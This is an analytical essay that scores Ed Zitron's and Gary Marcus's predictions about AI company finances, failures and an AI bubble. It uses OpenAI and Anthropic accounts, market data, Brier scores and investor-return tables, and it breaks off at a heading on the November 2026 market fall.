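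Zitron's 2024 essay left out most of this. He wrote that OpenAI had not managed to reduce its costs, and that cutting prices would raise those costs because more customers would use a service that lost money. He also saw no sign that the models could do significantly more than they already did. If both assumptions had held, the race to the bottom would have been as damaging as he expected.

In *Reality Check*, Zitron stuck to the first assumption and dismissed Casey Newton's objection that "inference costs are coming down" (inference is the running of a finished model). OpenAI's accounts support Newton's objection. The company spent 72 cents of every dollar of revenue on providing its service in 2024 and 57 cents in 2025. It was also cutting many of its prices, so the drop is hard to explain unless each answer became cheaper to produce.

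### Did competition cause the losses?

Marcus has argued that the lack of a moat brings in competitors, competitors start price wars, and price wars make profits scarce. Profits were scarce in 2025, but price wars were not the direct cause. A price war should lower the gross margin, but OpenAI's rose. The company had $5.6 billion left after paying the costs of providing its service, but it spent $19.2 billion on research and development. More than half of that went to Microsoft, most likely for the computing power to train new models.

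Marcus could reasonably reply that OpenAI had to spend that much because its lead was so short. If it had stopped developing new models at the start of 2025, DeepSeek would have matched its best product within weeks, for a fraction of the price. Research is then more like a recurring expense of keeping customers than an investment that a company can cut back once it is established. On this view, the weak moat did cause the losses, by raising research spending rather than lowering prices.

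If price wars are the problem, margins should shrink as more competitors arrive. But if the problem is research spending, a company can become profitable even with strong competitors, once its revenue grows faster than that spending.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's results support the second explanation. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company nearly broke even on an operating basis in the first half of 2026. Its second-quarter profit margin was 19%, excluding employees' stock awards and some other costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue for each dollar spent on computing power rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

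| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.81 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.04 |

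OpenAI's latest loss may not be strictly comparable with the audited figures, since Dina (2026) describes it as adjusted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

Anthropic managed this during a fierce price war. In March, Dubach (2026) found in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that an open-weight Chinese model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests for $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet. In July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. In *China catches up*, Marcus saw the "ultimate culmination" of his argument and expected price wars to push token prices close to zero. After reports that OpenAI was considering deep price cuts, he wrote in *OpenAI is pondering “drastic” price cuts* that this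 fit his January 2024 forecast "100%".

OpenAI has weakened in ways that partly support Zitron. It defined the market in 2023 but is no longer the biggest seller, with second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion against Anthropic's $11.6 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that by the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. This is the best evidence so far for Zitron's idea that competition would hold OpenAI back. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI while charging many times more than the cheapest alternatives, and the number of customers paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900.

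The forecast of thin profits could still prove right about Anthropic. The company has warned investors to expect further losses, and it has signed $630 billion in contracts for computing power, about 70% of which it cannot cancel. If a cheaper rival took its customers, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of that computing power.

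## Scoring forecasts of company failure: Ed Zitron on OpenAI and Big Tech

Zitron has made bolder forecasts than Marcus about particular companies. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote that OpenAI might be close to collapse, that Meta was dying, and that Google had set an absurd target for its Gemini chatbot. By the end of 2025 all three companies were growing quickly, and Gemini had beaten the target by half. Zitron was much better at forecasting what AI would cost. He correctly predicted that OpenAI would lose enormous sums and need more money than any startup had ever raised.

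Of the 15 forecasts in the table below, three are true, four are partly true, five are false and three cannot be scored. In four of the five false forecasts, Zitron underestimated how fast a business would grow or how much the technology would improve.

### Fifteen forecasts

Most of the forecasts come from five posts in Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At: *Have We Reached Peak AI?* (March 2024), *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), *The Subprime AI Crisis* (September 2024), *Godot Isn't Making it* (December 2024) and *OpenAI Is A Systemic Risk To The Tech Industry* (April 2025). Luu reports the forecasts about Meta, Gemini and the programming tool Cursor.

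| Date | Forecast | Outcome by 31 December 2025 | Verdict | Disputed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI has "three quarters to prove itself"; then usage drops and big tech's revenue suffers | ChatGPT's weekly users reached 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025; big tech's revenue grew | False | Yes |
| March 2024 | Hallucinations "are not going away" | They became rarer but did not go away | True | Little |
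| March 2024 | OpenAI's Sora will not make movies and will keep making "horrifying" near-humans | Sora 2 made only short clips, but its people looked far more realistic | Partly true | Yes |
| July 2024 | Transformer models show no sign of being able to do "significantly more" | Reasoning models and agents did much more | False | Yes |
| July 2024 | OpenAI will raise another "huge, industry-defining round" | It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion in 2025 | True | Little |
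| July 2024 | OpenAI can last more than two years only if it meets five conditions | The two years were not over | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| September 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic will have to raise prices | OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.2 than for the model before it, but Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus | Partly true | Yes |
| November 2024 | Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft don't know how to grow | All three increased their revenue by at least 15% in 2025 | False | Yes |
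| December 2024 | OpenAI's next model, "Orion", will underwhelm, and so will its competitors' models | Orion came out as GPT-4.5 and disappointed many people; DeepSeek's R1 impressed them | Partly true | Yes |
| 2025 | Gemini cannot realistically reach 500 million users by the end of the year | It reached 750 million | False | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's plan for $12.7 billion in revenue is "utter bollocks" | Revenue was $13.07 billion, but part of the plan fell short | Partly true | Yes |
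| April 2025 | OpenAI will spend at least $28 billion in 2025 and lose over $14 billion | It spent $34 billion and had an operating loss of $20.9 billion | True | Little |
| April 2025 | OpenAI is unlikely to restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year | It completed a restructuring in October | False | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI is on course to run out of money or computing power | Neither had happened, and Zitron gave no deadline | Cannot be scored | Yes |
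| 2025 | Cursor has no realistic buyer | Nobody had bought it, and Zitron gave no deadline | Cannot be scored | Yes |

By Zitron's own account, the disaster in his first forecast was due. The forecast looks conditional on AI not proving itself in time, and he thought it hadn't, writing in December 2024 that the industry still had no "killer apps" except ChatGPT.

Critics often quote a different passage about ChatGPT's popularity. Hacker News forum user simianwords, who collected Zitron's old predictions, quotes him as writing that consumers seemed to have lost interest, because ChatGPT's visits in January 2024 were 11% below their peak. That passage describes past traffic, so it shouldn't count as a forecast. The March post does count, because Zitron says in it what will happen "once usage drops".

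The same collection includes Zitron's remark that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". One person replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a business that justified its costs, and that Sora's later disappearance had proved him right. "Fixed" could also mean free of obvious mistakes, which Sora 2 was not. The remark is hard to prove wrong on either reading, whereas his prediction about "horrifying human-adjacent creatures" was specific enough to fail.

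### Why models kept improving

Zitron thought language models were near their limit for two main reasons. He expected developers to run out of text to train them on, and he cited the worry that training models on other models' output would ruin them. He also thought hallucinations could not be fixed, so businesses could never rely on the answers.

Both problems were real, but developers found ways around them. They made up for the shortage of text by training models on automatically graded problems. As for hallucinations, Luu had pointed out in 2024 that AI could already write halfway decent code if a program kept rerunning the AI until the code compiled and passed its tests. Code that calls an invented function fails such a test, and the model has to try again.

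In July 2024 Zitron discussed a news report that OpenAI was working on advanced reasoning under the name Strawberry. He thought success might take "entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics" and was "very, very unlikely". About six weeks later OpenAI released the result as o1, and Zitron called it a "big, stupid magic trick". He had tested it, and it did make silly mistakes, such as counting two Rs in "strawberry". He took these mistakes as evidence that OpenAI was out of ideas, but reasoning was the main source of progress over the following year.

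### Revenue, prices and Orion

Zitron listed where OpenAI expected to get the $12.7 billion in its revenue plan, including $3 billion from agents, and then wrote, "This, of course, is utter bollocks." If "this" meant the total, he was wrong. He has a better case if he meant only the agent revenue, which he thought was really a promise by the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy OpenAI's products. SoftBank accounted for only $862 million of OpenAI's revenue that year, as Where's Your Ed At later reported, and OpenAI made up the difference from other sources.

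The forecast about prices has held up better than most. Zitron argued that AI companies were selling their models far below cost, and that startups and software firms had built products on those low prices. He called this a "subprime AI crisis", after the cheap mortgages behind the 2008 financial crash. By the end of 2025, prices had moved in both directions. In April 2026, he reported from leaked documents that Microsoft would start charging users of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, by the token and tighten their usage limits. DSHR's Blog (2026) took this as a sign that AI companies could no longer afford to delay price increases. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, Zitron says the crisis has started. But he had suggested that charging the full cost might mean prices 10 to 100 times as high, and prices have not risen nearly that much.

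Zitron was right about OpenAI's Orion model but wrong about OpenAI's competitors. His post calls Orion "otherwise known as GPT-5", though OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. The mistake doesn't change his score, because both models disappointed many people.

The score for the Cursor forecast depends on the cut-off date. Zitron (2025) argued in an August podcast episode, *The AI Money Trap, Part One*, that high valuations had made AI startups "impossible targets for acquisition or IPO". At the end of 2025 Cursor was still independent, which fits his view but doesn't prove it. Luu reports that Cursor has since sold for $60 billion and counts the forecast as a failure, which is correct if evidence from 2026 is included.

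### Luu's review

Luu's 2026 review checks Zitron's record in detail. It started with a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking his failed predictions. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so its author might have picked unusually bad examples.

To get a fairer selection, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. ChatGPT sometimes labeled a prediction as failed when Luu thought Zitron had meant something else. Luu also left out predictions that no event could disprove, that were true almost by definition, or whose deadlines had not arrived.

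Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about almost everything that remained, and that his reasoning was usually wrong too. The Reddit author had chosen some of the more absurd-sounding predictions, but the others were just as wrong. Luu found few checkable predictions from November 2025 on. By then Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time".

Luu worked through one example at length, a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said big tech was forcing AI into its products because it no longer knew how to grow. The companies' revenue had been growing before the talk and kept growing after it:

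| Period | Meta | Alphabet (Google's parent) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $135 billion (+16%) | $307 billion (+9%) | $228 billion (+12%) |
| 2024 | $165 billion (+22%) | $350 billion (+14%) | $262 billion (+15%) |
| 2025 | $201 billion (+22%) | $403 billion (+15%) | $305 billion (+17%) |
| First half of 2026 | $117 billion (+30%) | $230 billion (+23%) | $173 billion (+18%) |

Operating profit also rose in 2025, by 20% at Meta, 15% at Alphabet and 21% at Microsoft. A company that grows by a fifth every year is not dying in any ordinary sense, although Luu allows that Meta could be dying but not dead yet.

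Zitron's evidence for Meta's decline was an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users. Most other estimates showed an increase, and so did Meta's own figures for its products. At Google, he blamed an executive who had allegedly made search worse to raise revenue. Luu replies that this would have made Google richer, at least at first, so it can't explain why the company was supposedly desperate in 2024. Google also had other large businesses, such as YouTube and cloud computing.

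Luu objects just as strongly to Zitron's confidence. Zitron called 500 million Gemini users "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Luu takes language like that to mean near-certainty, in some cases 99.9999% or more. A forecaster that sure should almost never be wrong, and a single miss at that level gets a Brier score of almost exactly 1, the worst possible. A reader of Luu's noticed that the Gemini forecast contradicts the talk, because if Google was desperate enough to force AI into all its products, it could easily have found 500 million users.

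Luu made at least one correction after publishing the review. A reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had scored as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and Luu agreed but complained that the original was unclear. Luu also warns that the review almost certainly contains other mistakes, because reading many bad arguments in a row makes a reviewer careless. Checks with ChatGPT and Claude turned up minor errors, which Luu fixed. Luu thinks a team of people scoring independently would do better.

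The review is convincing about the predictions it covers, because most of the outcomes are publicly reported numbers. It is weaker as a measure of Zitron's overall accuracy. ChatGPT may have favored his most famous predictions, which are often the ones people mock, and a single reviewer with a low opinion of him decided which to keep. Leaving out the nearly certain predictions also removes some easy successes. Two of the three true forecasts in the first table, on hallucinations and on OpenAI's next funding round, were almost as safe. The third, about OpenAI's losses, is better evidence of skill.

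### "Collapse or raise more money"

The Reddit post also accused Zitron of predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Zitron wasn't wrong.

Luu didn't give Zitron credit for the forecast, though. A company can pay its bills from its own income, get more money from investors or lenders, or fail. OpenAI's own projections showed it losing money for years, which ruled out the first option. The forecast covered both of the others, so it was almost certain to come true. Luu would have given it a probability of at least 99.9%. At 99.9%, a correct forecast gets a Brier score of (0.999 − 1)² = 0.000001, which is almost perfect, but an investor couldn't use this one to judge which of the two outcomes to expect.

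To make it informative, Zitron would have had to say how likely one of them was:

> There is a 50% chance that OpenAI will file for bankruptcy, shut down or sell itself by 31 December 2025.

Since none of those things happened, that forecast scores 0.25. Someone who had put the chance at 5% would have scored 0.0025.

Zitron's July 2024 essay on OpenAI's survival was also retold without its qualifications. He wrote that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse". By October, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *It’s only making a few people money, and they’re mostly bad* (2024), summarized his view as OpenAI having "basically" no way to survive more than a couple of years.

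But the essay did make a claim that could turn out false. Zitron hypothesized that to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to do all of the following:

- manage its difficult relationship with Microsoft, which was both its main backer and a competitor;
- raise more money than any startup in history, and keep doing so;
- make a breakthrough that cut the cost of its models enormously;
- make another that opened up uses no AI researcher had even thought possible;
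- find uses that both created jobs and fully automated existing ones, on a scale that justified the investment.

The two years ended in late July 2026, after the cut-off, and OpenAI was still in business. It had met the second condition and arguably the third, since the price of a given level of ability had fallen sharply. It had not met the fourth, because people mostly pay OpenAI for chatbots and programming agents, which researchers had imagined long before 2024. OpenAI survived without meeting a condition Zitron considered essential, so on the evidence from 2026 his hypothesis was false.

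He also misjudged investors. He thought OpenAI would probably manage one more huge round, but that doing it several times was "very, very unlikely". In April 2025, while OpenAI was raising $40 billion, he saw "no way" for it to keep raising money at that rate. Its next round, in 2026, was for $122 billion. Where's Your Ed At's *The OpenAI Bubble* puts the amount OpenAI had received so far at $50 billion or more.

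### The WeWork comparison

Marcus suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might one day be seen as the WeWork of AI. WeWork rented out shared offices, and investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019. That autumn it abandoned its plan to sell shares to the public, and SoftBank rescued it at a small fraction of that valuation. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

The suggestion isn't an either-or forecast, but it is just as hard to get wrong. "Might" allows for the opposite, Marcus set no deadline, and he didn't say who would have to see OpenAI that way. The comparison could also mean bankruptcy, a collapse in valuation, or just a company that had fooled its investors. So it cannot be scored. A fair version might have been:

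> By 31 December 2025, OpenAI will file for bankruptcy or sell shares at a price at least 80% below its previous peak.

A forecast that OpenAI would collapse like WeWork by the cut-off would have been false. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in February 2024, $157 billion that October, $300 billion in the spring of 2025 and $500 billion in October 2025. These valuations don't rule out a later collapse, because WeWork's valuation also rose until shortly before its own.

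Marcus made a related forecast in 2026. He wrote in *OpenAI is probably toast* that if venture capital dried up, "they are toast", and he saw signs that Nvidia and SoftBank were losing interest. His conditional claim is very likely correct, because a company that loses billions of dollars a quarter can't last long without new money. Whether the money would stop was harder to predict, and SoftBank went on to commit another $30 billion.

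Zitron makes a similar conditional argument about OpenAI's computing suppliers. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle and CoreWeave, he says, they would not have the cash to meet their own debts (Quartz, 2026). This argument could be right even if OpenAI never fails, and it has outside support. S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade and named OpenAI as a key risk.

### Reporting and forecasting

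Many of Zitron's defenders don't mind that his forecasts failed. One replied to simianwords that nobody can time the end of a bubble, and that Zitron's predictions "aren't relevant" but his analysis and data are. They have a point about the data. Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts and the scoop on GitHub Copilot, which was useful even to people who disagree with him about where AI is going.

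He was also right that OpenAI would need an extraordinary amount of money. In July 2024 he guessed that the company would have to raise $20 billion over two years just to "stay in the game". It raised more than twice that by the end of 2025.

The weakness is in Zitron's conclusions from the figures. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI "loses money on every single user". If that were true, growth would only have hastened the company's failure. Obsolete argues that financial data have since disproved the claim, and that this is crucial. A company that makes money on its average customer can eventually grow enough to cover even very high fixed costs, such as research. OpenAI's gross margin of 43% in 2025 suggests that it was such a company. According to Obsolete, Zitron now seems to argue that the cost of training models should count as well. That is a reasonable way to assess whether OpenAI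 can ever make a profit, but it differs from his earlier claim that the company loses money on every user.

His arithmetic isn't always reliable either. Zitron once estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested something was wrong with the company's own figures. In a comment that Luu quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported that Zitron's spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and skipped the rest of October. Someone else noticed that it also included a February 30. Once Lee corrected the dates, Anthropic's figures made sense. Anthropic was earning about $416 million a month by late July, according to figures in Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is A Money Trap*, so counting two months as one left out revenue equal to more than a tenth of Zitron's total.

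*Vanity Fair* asked Zitron in 2026 about the predictions he had got wrong since 2024. He answered that he had learned a lot since then. Heer thinks he brushed the question off, and notes that the mistakes Luu's review found continue until November 2025. But in April 2025 Zitron had promised that if he turned out to be wrong about OpenAI, he would explain "exactly how, and why", and what mistakes had led him there.

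In the same interview he said that language models were probably a $30-billion-a-year industry once you "remove all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic together were already selling much more than that, but he didn't say how much of their revenue to remove, so nobody can check his estimate.

### AI companies that did fail

Several well-known AI startups had failed or lost their independence by the end of 2025. Humane, which made a wearable AI assistant, sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million in February 2025 and shut the device down. Builder.ai, an app-building startup that investors had valued at more than $1 billion, became insolvent that May after overstating its sales.

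Others survived in name while a bigger company hired their best people. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot company Inflection in March 2024, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI that August. In July 2025, OpenAI's $3 billion deal to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, collapsed. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and several senior employees and paid $2 billion to license its technology (Evans, 2025). Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days.

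Neither Zitron's five posts nor Marcus's lists for 2024 and 2025 named any of these companies as likely to fail. Zitron's July 2024 essay mentions Inflection, but Microsoft had already absorbed it by then. He worried instead about OpenAI, CoreWeave and Anthropic. He feared for Anthropic because it had "less money, less revenue" and was losing just as much. All three were still operating at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI.

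The skeptics mostly aimed at the best-known companies, which could also raise money most easily. Small startups often fail, so predicting that many AI startups would go under would have been safe, but correctly naming them would have been impressive. Zitron came closest with his subprime argument, which held that companies built on someone else's model were vulnerable to that supplier's decisions. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with little notice. But it did so because OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, not because it could no longer afford to sell Claude cheaply.

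## Scoring forecasts that have no date: the AI bubble

Marcus and Zitron have also predicted that the whole industry will crash. Both have called AI a bubble for years, but it had not burst by the end of 2025. Of the ten predictions in the table below, five cannot be scored because they had no deadline, were too hedged to be proved wrong, or concerned 2026. Of the other five, four were false and one was partly true. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, and Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. How much credit he should get depends on how useful a warning is when it comes early.

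### The calls and what followed

Marcus made his first forecast in August 2023, in the essay *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* He argued that if developers could not fix hallucinations, generative AI "probably isn't going to make a trillion dollars a year". In August 2024, while chip shares were sliding, he wrote that the bubble might be about to collapse. In his list for 2025, he predicted with medium confidence that AI valuations might start to fall that year.

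Marcus then made several calls in 2025. In March he wrote in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come* that the bubble's deflation "may have already started". In August, after the GPT-5 launch, he wrote in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* that it was "definitely not out of the question". In September he called the excitement over Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with computing power "peak bubble". Later that year he announced, "It's all over now, Baby Blue", and said 2026 would probably be the year "it all falls apart". In December he predicted that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble".

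Zitron set deadlines twice. In March 2024 he gave AI three quarters to prove itself, and he later said the bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". By November 2025 he had decided that attaching dates to his predictions wasn't very useful.

| Date | Call | What followed | Verdict at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Marcus: generative AI might be a dud | Within a year Nvidia's share price more than doubled, and OpenAI's valuation rose from about $29 billion to at least $80 billion | Cannot be scored |
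| March 2024 | Zitron: three quarters to prove itself | Nvidia rose about 30% in a year | False |
| August 2024 | Marcus: collapse may be imminent | Nvidia rose about 60% in a year, and OpenAI reached $300 billion | False |
| January 2025 | Marcus: valuations may start to fall in 2025 | Nvidia rose 39% in 2025, and OpenAI reached $500 billion | False |
| March 2025 | Marcus: deflation may have started | Nvidia rose by two-thirds by the end of the year | False |
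| August 2025 | Marcus: deflation "not out of the question" | Nvidia set new records in summer 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| September 2025 | Marcus: Oracle deal is "peak bubble" | Oracle lost more than a third by the end of the year, but Nvidia rose to a new record in October | Partly true |
| Late 2025 | Marcus: "all over now", with 2026 the likely year of collapse | Records in summer 2026, then a sharp fall in November | Cannot be scored |
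| December 2025 | Marcus: 2025 was the peak | The same | Cannot be scored |
| Deadline June 2026 | Zitron: pops by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation in May | Cannot be scored |

Informed people disputed all of these predictions, though less so by late 2025. In a Bank of America survey that October, 54% of fund managers thought AI stocks were in a bubble, up from 41% a month earlier. Belief in a bubble was now the majority view among them, but predicting when it would burst was still risky.

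Several of Marcus's calls came during or just after a market fall. In August 2024, when the S&P 500 had its worst day in two years, Fortune (2024) described a "growing sense that the Generative AI bubble has begun to deflate". When Marcus wrote in March 2025, Nvidia was down 17.75% for the year. That August, a selloff had taken $1 trillion off the value of the S&P 500, according to Fortune (2025). In all three cases Nvidia reached a new high within about three months, so the falls that made his calls look timely were a poor guide to what came next.

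### Valuations in 2025

The forecast for 2025 is the easiest to check, because it named a year and something investors measure:

| Company | Earlier valuation | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $157 billion (October 2024) | $500 billion (October 2025) |
| Anthropic | $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $183 billion (September 2025) |
| Nvidia | $3.3 trillion (end of 2024) | $4.5 trillion (end of 2025) |

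Marcus's best defense is that his forecast was about when valuations would "start" to fall. Nvidia's share price fell 37% between early January and early April 2025, and it ended the year about 10% below its October high. Mind Matters (2025) reported in December that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost about 45% since October. If those declines had continued, 2025 would have been the year when valuations started to fall.

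Mind Matters also pointed out that investors could sell shares in CoreWeave but not in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private. A private company gets a new valuation mostly when it raises money or lets employees sell shares, and it usually does that when buyers are keen. So a fall in a private company's value can go unseen for months, which puts a skeptic at a disadvantage. But OpenAI and Anthropic both completed deals in the second half of 2025 at about three times their earlier valuations, so the forecast is false.

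### Why an undated call can't fail

On one jittery day for tech stocks, Marcus wrote, "I still expect the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later," adding, "Maybe not today, but eventually." Because this forecast has no deadline, it can come true, but no rise in share prices can prove it false.

Such a forecast is also very likely to come true in the end. Nvidia's share price fell by more than half in 2002, 2008, 2018 and 2022, or about once every six or seven years since the company went public in 1999. That suggests a base rate of roughly 15% a year. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of at least one such fall in ten years is:

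1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80

Someone who predicted a crash every January would therefore probably be right within a decade, without knowing anything about AI.

A hedge can make a forecast as hard to score as a missing date does. Marcus named 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, then immediately added, "Valuations may go up before they fall". But if valuations go up after 2025, 2025 was not their peak. He may have meant that enthusiasm had peaked rather than prices, since he also expected Wall Street to lose confidence, but then he would have needed to say how to measure it.

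Zitron's deadlines made his forecast easy to check. The three quarters passed, and in the summer of 2026 Nvidia was setting records instead of collapsing. He is right that dates make things harder for a forecaster, but a reader deciding whether to keep a pension in technology shares needs to know whether to expect the crash in six months or ten years.

### Defining the crash in advance

One remedy is to say beforehand what would count as a crash. A reader responding to Marcus in August 2024 suggested that Nvidia, then trading at about $107, would have to fall to about $50 before anyone could say the bubble had popped. Its lowest close from then through the end of 2025 was about $94, so by that rule the bubble had not popped.

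A rule based on one company is fragile, however, and a brief panic shouldn't count. A better version might be:

> Before 31 December 2025, equal holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle will spend six months in a row at least 40% below their previous peak.

This forecast would have been false. The six months matter as much as the 40%, because under a rule that required only a 30% fall in Nvidia's share price, the bubble would have counted as over in April 2025, and the price then almost doubled by the end of the year.

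The score also depends on which companies the scorer looks at. *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by 16 November 2026, Oracle had fallen about 61% since Marcus called its deal the peak. A scorer who looked only at Oracle would conclude that the bubble had burst and that Marcus had timed it almost perfectly, but Anthropic's valuation multiplied over the same period.

### Turning the call into a yearly probability

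Another remedy is to ask forecasters for a probability every year and score each answer. Suppose several forecasters state each August, starting in 2023, the chance that Nvidia's share price will fall by half within 12 months. It didn't in the first three years, two of which ended before the cut-off. Now suppose it does in the fourth year, which ends in August 2027.

A forecaster who says 70% every year gets a Brier score of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 in each of the first three years, and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 in the year of the crash. The average is:

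(3 × 0.49 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.39

The next table compares this with other probabilities.

| Stated chance each year | Average for the two years before the cut-off | Average for four years, with a crash in the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The forecaster who used the base rate of 15% does badly in the year of the crash, scoring 0.72, but still beats the 70% forecaster by a wide margin over the four years. The 70% forecaster's better score in the crash year doesn't make up for the three years when no crash came.

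A forecaster could do much better, with an average score of 0.04, by saying 15% for three years and then 70% just before the crash. A score like that requires some idea of when the danger has risen, so nobody can get it by repeating the same warning.

Marcus's own probabilities are unknown. "May be imminent" could mean 30%, which would give him a score of 0.09 for the first two years, or 80%, which would give him 0.64. Even a skeptic who dislikes naming dates could remove this ambiguity by adding a probability to each year's warning.

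### What an investor would have gained or lost

The economist Scott Sumner thinks counting hits and misses is the wrong way to score bubble calls. On Econlib in August 2023, he imagined an adviser who warns people off 100 speculative assets. Ninety-nine go to zero, and the other is Bitcoin, which the economist Tyler Cowen had called a bubble when it cost $30. Putting $30 into each asset would have cost $3,000, and the Bitcoin alone would have been worth nearly $30,000 by 2023. Anyone who followed the adviser would have missed that nearly tenfold gain, even though 99% of the warnings were right.

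Sumner concludes that a bubble call is useful only if people who act on it end up richer. One of his readers objected that the example works because it includes an asset that rose a thousandfold. If the hundredth asset had been Sydney property, which only doubled, the investor would have lost nearly everything and the adviser would have looked wise. The objection to the thought experiment is fair, but Nvidia's gains were much closer to Bitcoin's than to Sydney property's.

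The next table shows what $10,000 would have become if an investor had ignored Marcus and bought at the last closing price before each call or, for the March 2025 call, on the day itself. The Nasdaq Composite is an index of mostly technology shares. The figures leave out dividends.

| Purchase date | Nvidia, end of 2025 | Nasdaq, end of 2025 | Nasdaq, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2023 | $45,600 | $17,000 | $17,700 |
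| 2 August 2024 | $17,400 | $13,900 | $14,400 |
| 31 December 2024 | $13,900 | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| 27 March 2025 | $16,700 | $13,100 | $13,600 |

An investor who stayed out would have missed these gains, though cash in a savings account would have earned some interest. Shorting Nvidia, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and having to buy them back later, would have been far worse. Someone who shorted $10,000 of Nvidia in August 2023 would have been down about $35,600 by the end of 2025.

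Marcus wasn't giving investment advice, but selling Oracle when he called its deal the peak would have avoided a large loss. That call was about a particular company at a particular moment, and he made it after the share price had jumped rather than fallen.

Professional investors who believe in a bubble have to be more specific. *Markets plunge worldwide after ‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry reveals $1.1 billion* (Edwards, 2025) described a bet against AI stocks by Burry, who became famous for predicting the collapse of the US mortgage market. He used options, which gave him the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. The $1.1 billion was the value of the shares involved, and he stood to lose much less. The price and date determine whether such a bet succeeds, so the buyer loses it if the crash comes after the option expires.

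### Can someone spot a bubble without timing it?

The usual defense of undated predictions is that a bubble can be obvious even though its end is unpredictable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus says the timing always depended on psychology. Like the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down, investors would eventually notice the problem, but Marcus "couldn't really say" when.

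History gives this defense some support. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the Nasdaq stood at about 1,300. The index almost quadrupled by March 2000, so he seemed wrong for three years. It then fell to 1,114 in October 2002, below its level when he spoke. One of Sumner's readers added that people who bought at the 2000 peak waited 15 years to get their money back, and thought that warnings are a useful sanity check even without a date.

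Sumner replies that the concept of a bubble is useless if nobody can recognize one until afterward. He also insists on comparing the price after the crash with the price at the time of the warning. If Bitcoin fell from $30,000 to $50, he says, that would not vindicate someone who called it a bubble at $30. Greenspan's warning passes this test, at least for the Nasdaq. Marcus's first warning so far does not, because the Nasdaq would have to fall 44% from its close on 4 December 2026 to return to its August 2023 level.

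Sumner goes too far in saying that bubbles don't exist, but his test is a good way to decide who deserves credit. If a warning comes so early that prices never fall back to where they were when it was made, it was wrong about value as well as timing.

A skeptic can also avoid the timing problem by forecasting profits or revenue instead of share prices. In March 2025, for example, Marcus wrote that language models might "ultimately" be a $30 billion or $40 billion industry. Because he wrote "ultimately," the forecast can't be judged on 2025 alone. But OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so his estimate was much too low unless revenue later collapses. His 2023 doubt that generative AI would make a trillion dollars a year looks better, since the industry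 still makes far less than that.

### The market fall of November 2026

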